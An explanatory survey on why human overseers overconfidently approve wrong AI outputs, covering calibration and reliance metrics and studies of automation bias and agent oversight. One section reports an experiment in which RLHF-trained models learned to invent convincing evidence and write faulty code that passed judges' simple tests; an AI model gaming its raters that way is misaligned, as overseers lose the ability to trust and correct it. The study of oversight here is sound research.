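# Reducing human overseers' overconfidence when they judge AI outputs

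## What overconfident approval is and how it is measured

In human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI), people judge whether an AI system's outputs are right or acceptable. An output may be an answer to a question, a piece of code, a reading of a medical image, or an action that an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks in several steps) proposes to take. The person who judges the output is the overseer, also called a judge, rater or evaluator in experiments. Overseers can err by approving a wrong output or rejecting a right one. Overconfident approval means approving outputs with more confidence than their accuracy justifies.

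Confidence matters because people who doubt a mistaken belief tend to check and correct it. The Behavioural Insights Team, a British consultancy, gives the example of someone who vaguely thinks a meeting starts at three, checks the calendar and finds that it starts at two. Someone who felt certain would not have checked. Researchers have therefore tried many ways of lowering overseers' confidence in wrong outputs. But the same interventions often lower confidence in right outputs too, and measuring the two effects separately takes some care.

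### Where the judgments go

Developers of large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) have people rate or compare outputs, then train the model to produce more of what the raters preferred. If raters approve an error, training rewards it. How human mistakes pass into a model is easiest to see in simpler systems. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, had people label images of white blood cells as cancerous or not, and trained image classifiers on the labels. Classifiers trained on labels corrected for a bias the annotators shared detected cancerous cells better and gave more accurate probabilities.

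Companies also rely on human judgment to decide whether a system works well enough to release or keep running. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed agent systems in 26 domains, in which 74% of the systems relied primarily on human evaluation. Accuracy alone does not determine how much human review a system needs. The paper also cites a measurement in which two systems 0.3 points apart in accuracy needed 39.2% and 29.6% human review to reach the same reliability target.

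In everyday review, a programmer who works with a coding agent may be asked for permission to run dozens or hundreds of commands a day. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of these requests. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so this figure alone is little evidence of overconfidence. Anthropic also commissioned a coding study with 1,053 paid testers, in which one prompt partway through each session showed a plainly dangerous command in place of the real one. Testers refused it 143 times (13.6%). The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. Anthropic published these results in support of an automated check that replaces manual approval. The testers also had nothing of their own at risk, so users with real projects may do better, especially since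 Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants who reviewed an agent's actions as they came up approved 96 of the 238 actions that overstepped the agent's task (40.3%).

### Why overseers often know less than the model

People can usually check work they could have done themselves, but many overseers could not have done the work they judge. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) gave people exam questions from ten subjects, along with an LLM's answer and explanation. Most participants lacked expertise in the subjects, and they chose the model's answer in 82% of their responses. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39%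 of those questions, so their changes slightly reduced accuracy. This part of the study used GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, which current systems far surpass, so the gap in knowledge between models and overseers has probably widened.

Scalable oversight methods let weaker judges supervise AI systems that know more than they do. In a debate, two AIs or experts argue for opposing answers before a judge. In a consultancy, one AI or expert argues for a single answer. In an open consultancy, the AI or expert chooses that answer, much as an ordinary chatbot does. All these methods end with a judgment by a person, or by a weaker AI standing in for one, so AI safety researchers now study the psychology of that judgment.

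The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has sought proposals from cognitive scientists on a problem that its *Cognitive Science* agenda calls "systematic human error". It did so through an international research fund, now closed to applications, which awarded over £27 million to over 60 projects in its first round, according to the institute's *The Alignment Project*. The fund's backers include governments, philanthropies and companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. In the problem, a model produces outputs whose quality someone could in theory establish, even if nobody can see it at once. The model knows more about the task than its human raters and any AI assistants helping them, and developers use the ratings to train it. The institute asks how developers should arrange this process so that the model still learns to produce good outputs, given that raters have limited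 attention, flawed reasoning, biases and moral blind spots.

The institute breaks this down into smaller questions, many of them about what raters know about their own reliability. It asks whether training should give more weight to confident ratings, and whether people can learn how much time a given choice deserves. It also asks whether pooling several raters' judgments helps, and whether raters should discuss an output before they score it. Can a rater judge a strong model better after questioning it, and which questions help? Do raters rely on AI assistants more or less than the assistants' accuracy justifies? If one copy of a strong model points out the flaws in another copy's argument, can a person tell which of them is right? The institute also notes that auditors who watch AI systems for sabotage or other rare failures find almost nothing wrong, which makes it hard to stay attentive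 and may bias their judgment.

### Confidence, doubt and reliance

Metacognition is a person's monitoring and control of their own thinking, including their sense of being sure. In *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, Steyvers and Peters (2025) distinguish calibration from discrimination in a person's confidence. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy. When a well-calibrated person makes judgments with 80% confidence, about 80% of those judgments are right. Discrimination, which Steyvers and Peters call metacognitive sensitivity, is the ability to place more confidence in right outputs than in wrong ones.

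Overconfidence is a common failure of calibration in which people's confidence exceeds the accuracy of their judgments. The Behavioural Insights Team cites a review of several hundred studies in which the average gap was 15 percentage points, such as 70% confidence with 55% accuracy. The gap varies widely by occupation. In a study of more than 1,500 diagnoses, physicians who were 80% sure that a patient had pneumonia were right about 20% of the time, while US weather forecasters who gave an 80% chance of rain saw rain about 80% of the time. Forecasters learn within hours whether they were right, while physicians typically wait much longer.

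Tools that make oversight easier can widen the gap between overseers' confidence and their accuracy. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) designed an interface that spelled out an agent's assumptions and the requirements of its task. People who used it found errors faster and reported more confidence, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change.

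Discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, is a separate skill from calibration. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) illustrates this for language models with a system that attaches 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time. The system is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify which answers are wrong.

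Doubt can likewise be calibrated, meaning proportional to an output's chance of being wrong, or general, meaning that it lowers confidence in right and wrong outputs alike. For example, finding a contradiction in a proof gives a reader reason to doubt that proof in particular, while hearing that chatbots make things up gives a reason to doubt all their proofs equally. Doubt often begins with metacognitive conflict, the feeling that two candidate answers clash or that an answer clashes with what one knows. This feeling lowers confidence and prompts further thought. Whether the resulting doubt is calibrated depends on whether the feeling arises more often when the output is wrong.

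Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer and neglect evidence against it. Overseers who neglect that evidence feel no conflict about accepting the answer. One response is cognitive forcing, a design that makes people think before they can accept an answer, for example by requiring them to give their own answer first.

Reliance is a behavior, unlike confidence, which is a state of mind. Over-reliance means following wrong AI advice, and under-reliance means rejecting right advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) adopts a definition under which people rely on AI appropriately only if they can tell right advice from wrong and act on the difference. By that standard, a person who follows a very accurate AI on everything does not rely on it appropriately, no matter how good the results are.

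### Scoring confidence

Suppose an overseer judges $N$ outputs and states a confidence $c_i$, between 0 and 1, that output $i$ is right. Let $o_i$ be 1 if the output is right and 0 if it is wrong. The Brier score is the average squared distance between the two:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - o_i)^2$$

Lower is better. A perfect judge scores 0, and someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25.

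Expected calibration error (ECE) isolates calibration. The researcher sorts the judgments into $M$ bins by confidence and compares the average confidence in each bin, $\text{conf}(B_m)$, with the share of its outputs that are right, $\text{acc}(B_m)$. The bins count in proportion to the number of judgments in them, $|B_m|$:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{conf}(B_m)-\text{acc}(B_m)\bigr|$$

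The formula ignores the direction of each gap, so a high value can come from overconfidence, underconfidence or a mixture of the two. Diagnosing overconfidence also requires checking the sign of the gap.

For discrimination the usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC). The name refers to a type of graph, but the number has a simple meaning. Pick one right output and one wrong output at random; the AUC is the probability that the overseer had more confidence in the right one. With $n_R$ right outputs and $n_W$ wrong ones,

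$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{n_R\,n_W}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{right}}\;\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{wrong}}\Bigl(\mathbf{1}[c_i>c_j]+\tfrac12\,\mathbf{1}[c_i=c_j]\Bigr)$$

where each bracketed condition counts as 1 if it holds and 0 otherwise, so that ties count as half, by the usual convention. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Steyvers and colleagues found values of 0.59 to 0.60 for people who judged LLM answers from the models' ordinary explanations. The probabilities that the models themselves attached to their answers reached 0.75 to 0.78. In other words, the models held usable information about which answers were likely to be wrong, and little of it got through to the reader.

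### Scoring reliance

In many experiments on reliance, participants answer a question alone, see the AI's advice, and then answer again. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024), which tested several ways of presenting LLM advice, provides a set of measures suited to this two-stage design. The measures cover only cases in which the first answer and the advice disagree, because agreement leaves nothing to decide. Advice is helpful if following it would improve the answer, and harmful if following it would make the answer worse or no better. $PL$ counts the times people followed helpful advice, and $NS$ the times they rejected it. $PS$ counts the times people rejected harmful advice, and $NL$ the times they followed it.

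$$\text{RLR}=\frac{PL}{PL+NS}\qquad \text{RSR}=\frac{PS}{PS+NL}\qquad \text{ARR}=\frac{\text{RLR}}{1-\text{RSR}}$$

Relative LLM reliance falls when people under-rely on the LLM's advice, and relative self-reliance falls when they over-rely on it. The appropriate reliance ratio is the rate at which people follow helpful advice divided by the rate at which they follow harmful advice, so a ratio of 1 means they follow both equally often.

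These measures are based on a pair that Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023, which *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces. The older measure of self-reliance counts wrong advice only when the person's own first answer was right. For multiple-choice questions, Bo and colleagues also count cases in which the person and the AI give different wrong answers. Results from studies that use different versions are therefore not directly comparable.

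The ratio can be misleading because it can rise when people follow less advice of both kinds. Suppose people follow 80% of helpful advice and 60% of harmful advice, a ratio of 1.33. If a warning lowers both rates by 20 points, to 60% and 40%, the ratio rises to 1.5. Someone who follows 10% of helpful advice and 1% of harmful advice has a ratio of 10 but rejects 90% of the helpful advice. A higher ratio is an improvement only if the rate for helpful advice has not fallen.

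Overseers' confidence in an AI output can also differ from how much they rely on it. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts rated teaching videos with help from an AI judge, and the researchers planted errors in some of the judge's outputs. The experts' agreement scores separated planted errors from correct outputs fairly well, with an AUC of 0.77. But the experts revised their own ratings at nearly the same rate whether the AI output contained a planted error (21%) or was correct (17%). An intervention may therefore improve how overseers judge outputs while barely changing how they act on them, and a study must measure both to detect this.

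### Three overseers

Suppose a model produces 100 outputs, of which 75 are right. Overseer A is 90% sure that each output is right, and Overseer B is 75% sure. Overseer C is 85% sure of each right output and 45% sure of each wrong one. Approving a right output earns 1 point, approving a wrong one loses 4, and rejecting an output earns nothing. If an overseer's confidence in an output is $p$, approving it has an expected value of $p-4(1-p)=5p-4$ points. This is positive only when $p$ exceeds 0.8, so each overseer approves the outputs they are more than 80% sure of.

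| | Sure of right outputs | Sure of wrong outputs | Brier score | Calibration error | AUC | Approves | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 90% | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.5 | all 100 | −25 |
| B | 75% | 75% | 0.1875 | 0 | 0.5 | none | 0 |
| C | 85% | 45% | 0.0675 | 0.225 | 1 | the 75 right ones | +75 |

C has the largest calibration error. Every output in the 85% bin is right, a gap of 15 points, and every output in the 45% bin is wrong, a gap of 45 points. Weighting each gap by its bin's share of the outputs gives 0.75 × 0.15 + 0.25 × 0.45 = 0.225. C still earns every available point. B is perfectly calibrated but useless, because anyone who knew the model's overall accuracy could have written 75% on every output without reading any of them.

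C's fault is also easier to fix. A manager who has C's record could learn to read 85% as "right" and 45% as "wrong". Relabelling B's numbers would not help, because they are all the same.

The Brier score ranks the three correctly because it measures both calibration and discrimination. When judgments are grouped by equal confidence, the score equals a calibration term (the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy) minus a discrimination term (how far the groups' accuracies spread around the overall accuracy), plus a constant that depends only on how often the model is right. For A this gives 0.0225 − 0 + 0.1875, for B 0 − 0 + 0.1875, and for C 0.0675 − 0.1875 + 0.1875. An intervention can lower the score by improving either calibration or discrimination, so a better score alone doesn't show that people have become better at spotting errors.

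Suppose a warning lowers A's confidence by 15 points on every output, making A identical to B. The calibration error drops from 0.15 to zero, the loss of 25 points disappears, and an experimenter could report success on both counts. But the only change in A's decisions is that A no longer approves anything. Whether that is an improvement depends on how many points a wrong approval loses. If it lost 2 points instead of 4, the threshold would be two-thirds and approving everything would earn 25 points. A warning that lowered A's confidence to 60% would then forfeit those 25 points. C would earn 75 points in either case.

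An overseer's job is to separate right outputs from wrong ones, and B is perfectly calibrated without separating them at all. Calibration is therefore less suitable as the main benchmark for overseers than for everyday judgment, where it may well be the right one. The Behavioural Insights Team argues for it there partly because most people can learn it, while the finer skills of a champion forecaster are out of reach for most. For overseers, discrimination limits how much benefit their doubt can bring, and calibration affects how much of that benefit is gained with a fixed threshold. If C had been 95% sure of the right outputs and 85% sure of the wrong ones, the AUC would still be 1, but every output would clear the 80% threshold and C would lose 25 points, as A does.

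Real overseers fall somewhere between B and C, and with middling discrimination they can avoid most errors only by rejecting many correct answers. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model that gets 25% of its answers wrong and has an AUC of 0.71. Cutting its error rate to 5% by withholding the least certain answers would mean discarding 52% of the correct ones. At an AUC of 0.85 the loss would be about 28%, and it would become negligible only at 0.95 or above. The simulated model filters its own answers, but the arithmetic is the same for a person who filters them. The people in Steyvers and colleagues' study had an AUC near 0.6, so they would presumably have had to discard even more.

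The amount of trust people place in an AI is hard to interpret without knowing which of its recommendations they trust. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) describes an AI that is right two-thirds of the time and a person who follows it two-thirds of the time. The pair reaches 100% accuracy if the person overrides only wrong recommendations, but 33.3% if the person overrides only right ones.

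Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, turn this observation into a method. They define reliance as the probability that a person goes with the AI when the two disagree, and they split the shortfall from the best attainable payoff into two parts. Reliance loss is what a person would lose by following the AI that often, even if they chose as well as possible when to follow it. Discrimination loss is the rest, which comes from following the AI in the wrong cases. Suppose a fourth overseer, D, approves exactly 75 of the 100 outputs but picks them at random. D would lose 18.75 points on average. An ideal judge who also approved 75 would earn 75 points, so D's reliance loss is zero and the entire shortfall of 93.75 points is discrimination loss. Guo and colleagues then divide such figures by the gain that human and AI could achieve together.

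The method was developed because the usual definition of appropriate reliance had led to contradictions. Human-AI teams often do better than the human alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests that people should have followed the AI more. But when researchers looked at individual decisions, most of the loss came from people accepting wrong advice, which suggests that they should have followed it less. Both can be true of a person who is poor at telling right advice from wrong. The remedy also depends on what the person gets wrong. Someone who misjudges the AI's overall accuracy may need only the correct figure, while someone who knows the figure and still trusts the AI in the wrong places needs a reason, or the means, to look more closely.

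### How the AI's error rate changes the results

Bo and colleagues showed participants good and bad advice equally often to observe reactions to both, and they caution that the resulting performance is not realistic. An AI that is wrong half the time yields as much evidence from each participant about harmful advice as about helpful advice, but it also makes any intervention that lowers trust look better than it would with a more accurate AI.

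The reason is arithmetic. Let $q$ be the share of the AI's outputs that are wrong. Suppose an intervention reduces how often people follow wrong outputs by $d_W$ percentage points and how often they follow right ones by $d_R$. The share of correct decisions to follow or reject then changes by

$$q\,d_W-(1-q)\,d_R$$

If an intervention produces purely general doubt, $d_W$ and $d_R$ are equal. When half the outputs are wrong ($q=0.5$), accuracy then does not change, so even a collapse in trust appears harmless. With an AI that is wrong 10% of the time, a 20-point drop in following both right and wrong outputs lowers accuracy by 16 points. A more selective intervention might cut the following of wrong outputs by 20 points and of right ones by 10. It raises accuracy by 5 points when half the outputs are wrong, breaks even when a third are wrong, and lowers accuracy by 7 points when 10% are wrong.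 Doubt is more useful if wrong approvals do more harm than wrong rejections. Under the payoffs of the three overseers, even general doubt is beneficial once more than one output in five is wrong.

The bias reverses when the AI is mostly right, because anything that raises trust then looks like better judgment. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations improved appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the researchers found no measurable difference between how much explanations increased people's use of right advice and of wrong advice, and they warn against concluding that explanations helped people tell the two apart.

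A study can also have a high error rate unintentionally. Steyvers and colleagues chose questions that covered the models' range of confidence roughly evenly, so they included many on which the models were unsure. The models correctly answered 55%, 50% and 63% of the questions in the three resulting sets. A participant with a fair idea of a model's usual accuracy would have looked overconfident on these sets, partly because the questions were harder than usual.

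Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024) varied the AI's error rate directly in *Beyond Recommender*. Their 140 participants sorted short news items into three categories, a task on which people alone are right about 80% of the time. Some worked with an AI that was 90% accurate and others with one that was 65% accurate, and the researchers told them the figure. The AI either recommended a category, laid out the evidence for and against each category without recommending any, or argued against the participant's first choice. With the 90% AI, plain recommendations led to the highest final accuracy. With the 65% AI, laying out the evidence led to the highest accuracy, though the difference was statistically significant only in comparison with arguing against the participant. Both alternatives also produced less over-reliance on the 65% AI than plain recommendations. The groups were small, at a little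 over twenty people each, but testing only one of the two AIs would have led to different advice for designers.

The error rate affects how people search as well as the score. When the things they are searching for become rare, people miss a larger share of them, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In experimental data that Epping and colleagues reanalysed, students classified blood cells after practice with feedback, and knew in advance what proportion would be cancerous. When that proportion was 10%, they missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells on average. Adding more raters did not help. If each of three independent raters spots a cancerous cell with probability $p$, a majority spots it with probability $p^3+3p^2(1-p)$, which is lower than $p$ whenever $p$ is below one half.

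Participants in an experiment where half the outputs are wrong are therefore more alert than a reviewer who sees one serious error a week. Anthropic's testers were closer to the reviewer's situation. They saw one dangerous command in a session of routine ones, and most of them approved it, although boredom and low stakes may partly explain this.

Some overseers, however, see frequent errors, because their organisations let the AI handle the cases on which it is confident and send people the rest. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 items left for people in this way and found that the AI was wrong on 76 of them (62%). An experiment in which half the AI's answers are wrong would, if anything, understate the problem for these reviewers. Seeing the AI's two most likely answers raised their accuracy on items where the AI was right but did not meaningfully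 raise it where the AI was wrong. Seeing the model's outputs directly led them to adopt its wrong answers more often than not.

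## Why fluent wrong answers win confident approval

People usually can't tell directly whether their judgments are right, so they go by a feeling of being sure, which depends on cues such as how quickly the answer came to mind. In *Meta-Reasoning*, Ackerman and Thompson (2017) review research on these feelings and how people act on them. Most of this research concerns answers that people come up with themselves, so it is uncertain how much of it holds for answers from an AI.

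### Ease and the feeling of rightness

A question often brings an answer to mind at once, along with a sense that the answer is correct, called the feeling of rightness. The stronger this feeling, the less time people spend reconsidering the answer and the less often they change it. Psychologists study this with a two-response method, in which participants give the first answer that comes to mind, often against a deadline, rate how right it feels, and then reconsider it.

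The feeling that an answer is right depends heavily on fluency, the perceived ease of answering. Answers that come quickly feel more right, whether or not they are. To test whether this is because people notice how long they took to enter the answer, the experiments in *Response generation, not response execution, influences feelings of rightness in reasoning* varied the entry time, which had no effect on the feeling. Answers that came to mind faster still felt more right, and people rethought them less.

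Overseers don't come up with the AI's answer themselves, so any sense of ease must come from something else, perhaps from how smoothly the text reads. In the closest parallel experiment in Ackerman and Thompson's review, people saw a scrambled word, then a proposed solution, and judged whether the solution was right. The researchers varied the delay before the solution appeared, and people were more likely to judge it right when the delay was shorter. Ease can therefore affect judgments of other people's answers too.

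Low confidence doesn't always stop people from answering. The longer they work on a problem, the less sure they need to be before they settle for an answer. Some give answers they are only 20% confident in, even when they could say "I don't know".

### When answers clash

A well-known puzzle shows where useful doubt can come from. Someone pays 110 cents in total for a bat and a ball. The bat is 100 cents dearer than the ball, and the puzzle asks for the ball's price. Most people think of 10 cents, but then the bat would cost 110 cents and the two together would cost 120. If the ball costs $x$ cents, then $x+(x+100)=110$, so $x=5$.

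The psychologist Wim De Neys and colleagues compared this puzzle with a version in which the bat costs 100 cents, so the intuitive answer of 10 cents is correct. People who answer 10 cents to the original puzzle tend to be less confident than people who solve the easy version, although they usually remain fairly confident. Their confidence is therefore calibrated to some extent. They seem to notice that 10 cents doesn't quite fit the question, even if they can't say why.

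Ackerman and Thompson describe a related feeling of error, which is stronger after wrong answers than after right ones. Participants in those experiments had no chance to correct themselves, so it remained unclear whether the feeling would have led them to think again.

Doubt of this kind also requires some knowledge. A person who doesn't know how to do the arithmetic knows nothing that conflicts with the answer of 10 cents, and many overseers are in that position with the outputs they judge.

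### What a ready-made answer changes

A person who works on a problem alone may think of several answers, get stuck, or notice a contradiction. An overseer who starts from a finished AI answer may never think of an alternative, so no conflict would arise and the answer would feel right by default. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) describes a similar process, in which instant and fluent AI answers remove the signs of difficulty that normally make people check, especially novices. This explanation is still a hypothesis, and its support is mostly indirect.

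Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, planted plausible errors in an LLM's responses and recorded what 77 people did on screen while they answered a quiz, summarised an article and planned a trip. Those who let more errors through tended to skip reading the task at the start and to copy and paste whole passages. Those who let fewer through read the task carefully first, which would give them something to compare the response with. This is only a correlation, and careful people may simply be more likely both to read the task and to catch errors.

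Koch (2026), in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, reviews research on how an AI's explanations affect people's judgment. Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations raised people's confidence without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. Explanations that showed where the person's reasoning differed from the model's, however, improved people's judgment of their own knowledge. One would expect this if people are overconfident because they see nothing that conflicts with their own reasoning.

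Other findings suggest that people often do have a rival answer and give it up. In *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance* (Ren, 2026), students answered each question and rated their confidence before they consulted ChatGPT. With ordinary access to ChatGPT, they still accepted 62.4% of its incorrect recommendations, and they ended up more confident than students who worked alone. Some may have started with the same wrong answer as ChatGPT, but it seems unlikely that all did. Liu and colleagues likewise saw people hesitate over a planted error, ask the LLM about it and then accept it.

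An overseer may thus approve a wrong output either because they feel no conflict or because they feel it and settle it in the AI's favour. Asking overseers to form their own answer first should help more when they would otherwise feel no conflict than when they trust the AI too much.

### Wrong advice and the disappearance of "I don't know"

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people in total. Each participant got the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that online text rarely mentions so that the LLM, Step 3.5 Flash, would invent answers, and it was wrong almost every time.

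In the first experiment, participants with AI access could ask the live model each question. The tool failed on about 10% of requests, so the later experiments used recorded answers. The third added financial stakes for half of the participants, who gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. The fourth reminded them of these stakes at every question. In the fifth, the AI's answer appeared automatically.

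| Experiment | Participants | Money at stake | Declined to answer, without AI → with AI | Answered correctly, without AI → with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 314 | no | 36% → 6% | – |
| 2 | 310 | no | 44% → 3% | – |
| 3 | 812 | no | 17% → 1% | 28% → 10% |
| 3 | | yes | 21% → 2% | 33% → 17% |
| 4 | 843 | no | 32% → 2% | 28% → 11% |
| 4 | | yes | 41% → 8% | 27% → 16% |
| 5 | 853 | no | 35% → 1% | 27% → 7% |
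| 5 | | yes | 39% → 7% | 27% → 14% |

In every experiment, access to AI nearly eliminated "I don't know" answers. In the pooled results for groups with no money at stake, the share of questions people answered correctly fell from 27.5% to 9.2%. People therefore used the AI's guesses both to fill gaps in their knowledge and in place of answers they would otherwise have got right.

Only the third experiment measured confidence. When no money was at stake, people without AI reported an average confidence of 30 on a scale of 0 to 100, close to the 28% of answers they got right. People with AI reported an average of 76, about 66 points above their share of correct answers. Earlier experiments by Shaw and Nave had also found that people who consulted an AI that gave wrong answers became less accurate and more confident.

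The researchers predicted that money would make people decline more often and that AI access would weaken this effect, but they found no sign of the weakening. In the fourth experiment, money increased how often people declined by 9 percentage points without AI and 6 points with it. But people with AI access and money at stake still declined far less often than people who had neither. Over the six questions in the fourth experiment, participants with money at stake lost about 3 cents on average without AI and about 36 cents with it.

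The money did change how people used the AI. In the fourth experiment, they consulted it on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and the share of questions they answered correctly rose from 11% to 16%. In the experiment where the advice appeared automatically, that share doubled from 7% to 14%. Money did not improve the answers of people without AI in either experiment. Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that people with AI access could still use their own judgment but were less willing to.

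The payoffs also help show that people's mistake was in how confident they felt, since deciding to answer was mostly sensible given that confidence. If $p$ is the chance of being right, answering earns $10p-10(1-p)=20p-10$ cents on average, which is positive only when $p$ is above one half. In the third experiment, people with AI and money at stake reported an average confidence of 74, and answering is the right choice for someone that sure.

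It is less clear why they felt so sure. Their confidence rose, even though advice that differs from one's own hunch ought to lower it. Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that people may have trusted the AI, that having an answer at hand may have made committing to one seem easier, or that fluent text may have cut off the doubt that normally makes people pause. Their design cannot separate these explanations because participants did not record their own answers before seeing the AI's. The questions were also all of one unusual kind, and nobody has tested whether advice that is usually right reduces "I don't know" answers as much.

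### Experts and bare suggestions

Trained professionals follow wrong suggestions too. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists classify mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each image. Its suggestions were correct for all 10 training images and wrong for 12 of the 40 that followed.

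| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience reduced the effect without removing it. The suggestions were categories on a scale, without persuasive text, so automation bias does not require fluent language. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical diagnosis, treats the idea that fluent language makes the bias worse as untested. Sánchez also warns that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single studies or studies with weak designs. The mammography experiment used a simulated AI, and radiologists may behave differently in a real clinic.

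In a smaller experiment on brain scans, the most experienced readers resisted false alarms. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined the same 20 cases with and without AI. When the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 23% of readings, down from 63% without AI. The share fell from 60% to 47% among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% among very experienced ones. Each group contributed only 30 such readings, so the contrast with the mammography result may be partly chance. It may also reflect the task, if experts find it easier to recognise a false aneurysm than to choose between neighbouring categories of suspicion.

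AI can also raise experts' confidence without changing what they conclude. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* describes radiology residents who reassessed mammograms after seeing an AI's output. When they changed their classification, they often said the AI had drawn attention to something they had missed, but when they changed only their confidence, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgment. A doctor can check the image for a missed finding that the AI points out, but the AI's agreement or disagreement alone gives the doctor nothing specific to check. The paper describes some of the resulting confidence as possible "passive reassurance".

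### Judging one's own work with AI

*AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people judge their own performance after working with AI. In the first study, 246 people attempted 20 logic problems from the US law school admission test and had to consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o) at least once per problem. On average, they got 13.0 problems right but thought they had got 16.5 right.

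Their confidence in individual answers was also a weak predictor of whether they were right. It averaged 82 for right answers and 77 for wrong ones, with an AUC of 0.62, close to the roughly 0.6 that Steyvers and colleagues found. For 36 participants, confidence predicted correctness no better than chance.

The second study added a group without AI and promised both groups extra pay for estimating their scores accurately. People with AI got 13.3 problems right and estimated 17.1, while people without it got 9.7 right and estimated 13.6. AI raised scores and estimates by about the same amount, so both groups overestimated their totals by nearly four problems. This comparison therefore doesn't show the gap between performance and self-assessment widening with AI, which is how Koch presents the findings.

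However, the groups may be overconfident for different reasons. In the first study, participants thought afterwards that ChatGPT alone would have solved 17.7 of the problems, but it actually averaged 13.7. Overestimating the AI's accuracy could therefore explain most of their overestimation of their own. Participants who reported more technical understanding of AI overestimated their scores slightly more.

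Few participants seem to have questioned ChatGPT's answers. In the first study, 59% described a high level of trust in ChatGPT, often copying in the question and accepting the answer. Participants sent 11,944 prompts, but only 3,074 remained after the researchers removed those that copied the question text. According to Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, most users rarely prompted ChatGPT more than once per question.

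### Training for approval

Training a model on human ratings rewards the errors that raters approve. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this training also makes a model's errors more convincing to people. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to score well on a measure that imitates human ratings. The researchers applied it to two small models, one for questions about long passages and one for programming problems. People then judged outputs from before and after training, with three minutes for each question and ten for each program.

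Training barely improved the models' correctness, but judges approved their outputs more often, by 6 to 14 percentage points. On questions the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of wrong answers judges approved rose from 41% to 65% with one measure of human preference and from 47% to 70% with another. For programs, it rose from 30% to 48%. Judges also became more confident in their mistakes. In the question task, they more often approved wrong answers with 100% confidence. For programs, most of the increase was in approvals with 75% confidence, perhaps because the judges knew programs can have hidden bugs.

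The trained question-answering model made more consistent arguments and invented evidence that people found more convincing. The programming model wrote faulty programs that passed the few simple tests judges tended to run. This was close to what its training had rewarded, which was passing the two simplest tests for each problem.

When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often when wrong, which suggests that the flawed reward was the cause. The experiment is best read as an early demonstration, because its models had seven billion parameters, far fewer than leading models have now, and its judges worked under tight time limits. The size of the effect may therefore differ in current training, but the mechanism would still apply wherever developers reward what looks right to a hurried judge.

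### When deferring is reasonable

Accepting a wrong answer is not always a failure of judgment. Suppose that a person is right with probability $a$ on a question with two options, that an AI is right with probability $b$, and that their errors are independent. When the two disagree, the probability that the AI is right is

$$\frac{b(1-a)}{b(1-a)+a(1-b)}$$

Suppose a person is right 60% of the time and an AI is right 90% of the time on questions with two possible answers. If their errors are independent, the AI is right in 86% of their disagreements. The person should therefore accept the AI's answer when they disagree, unless they have some special reason to think it is wrong in that case. An observer who looked only at the AI's errors would see the person accept every one.

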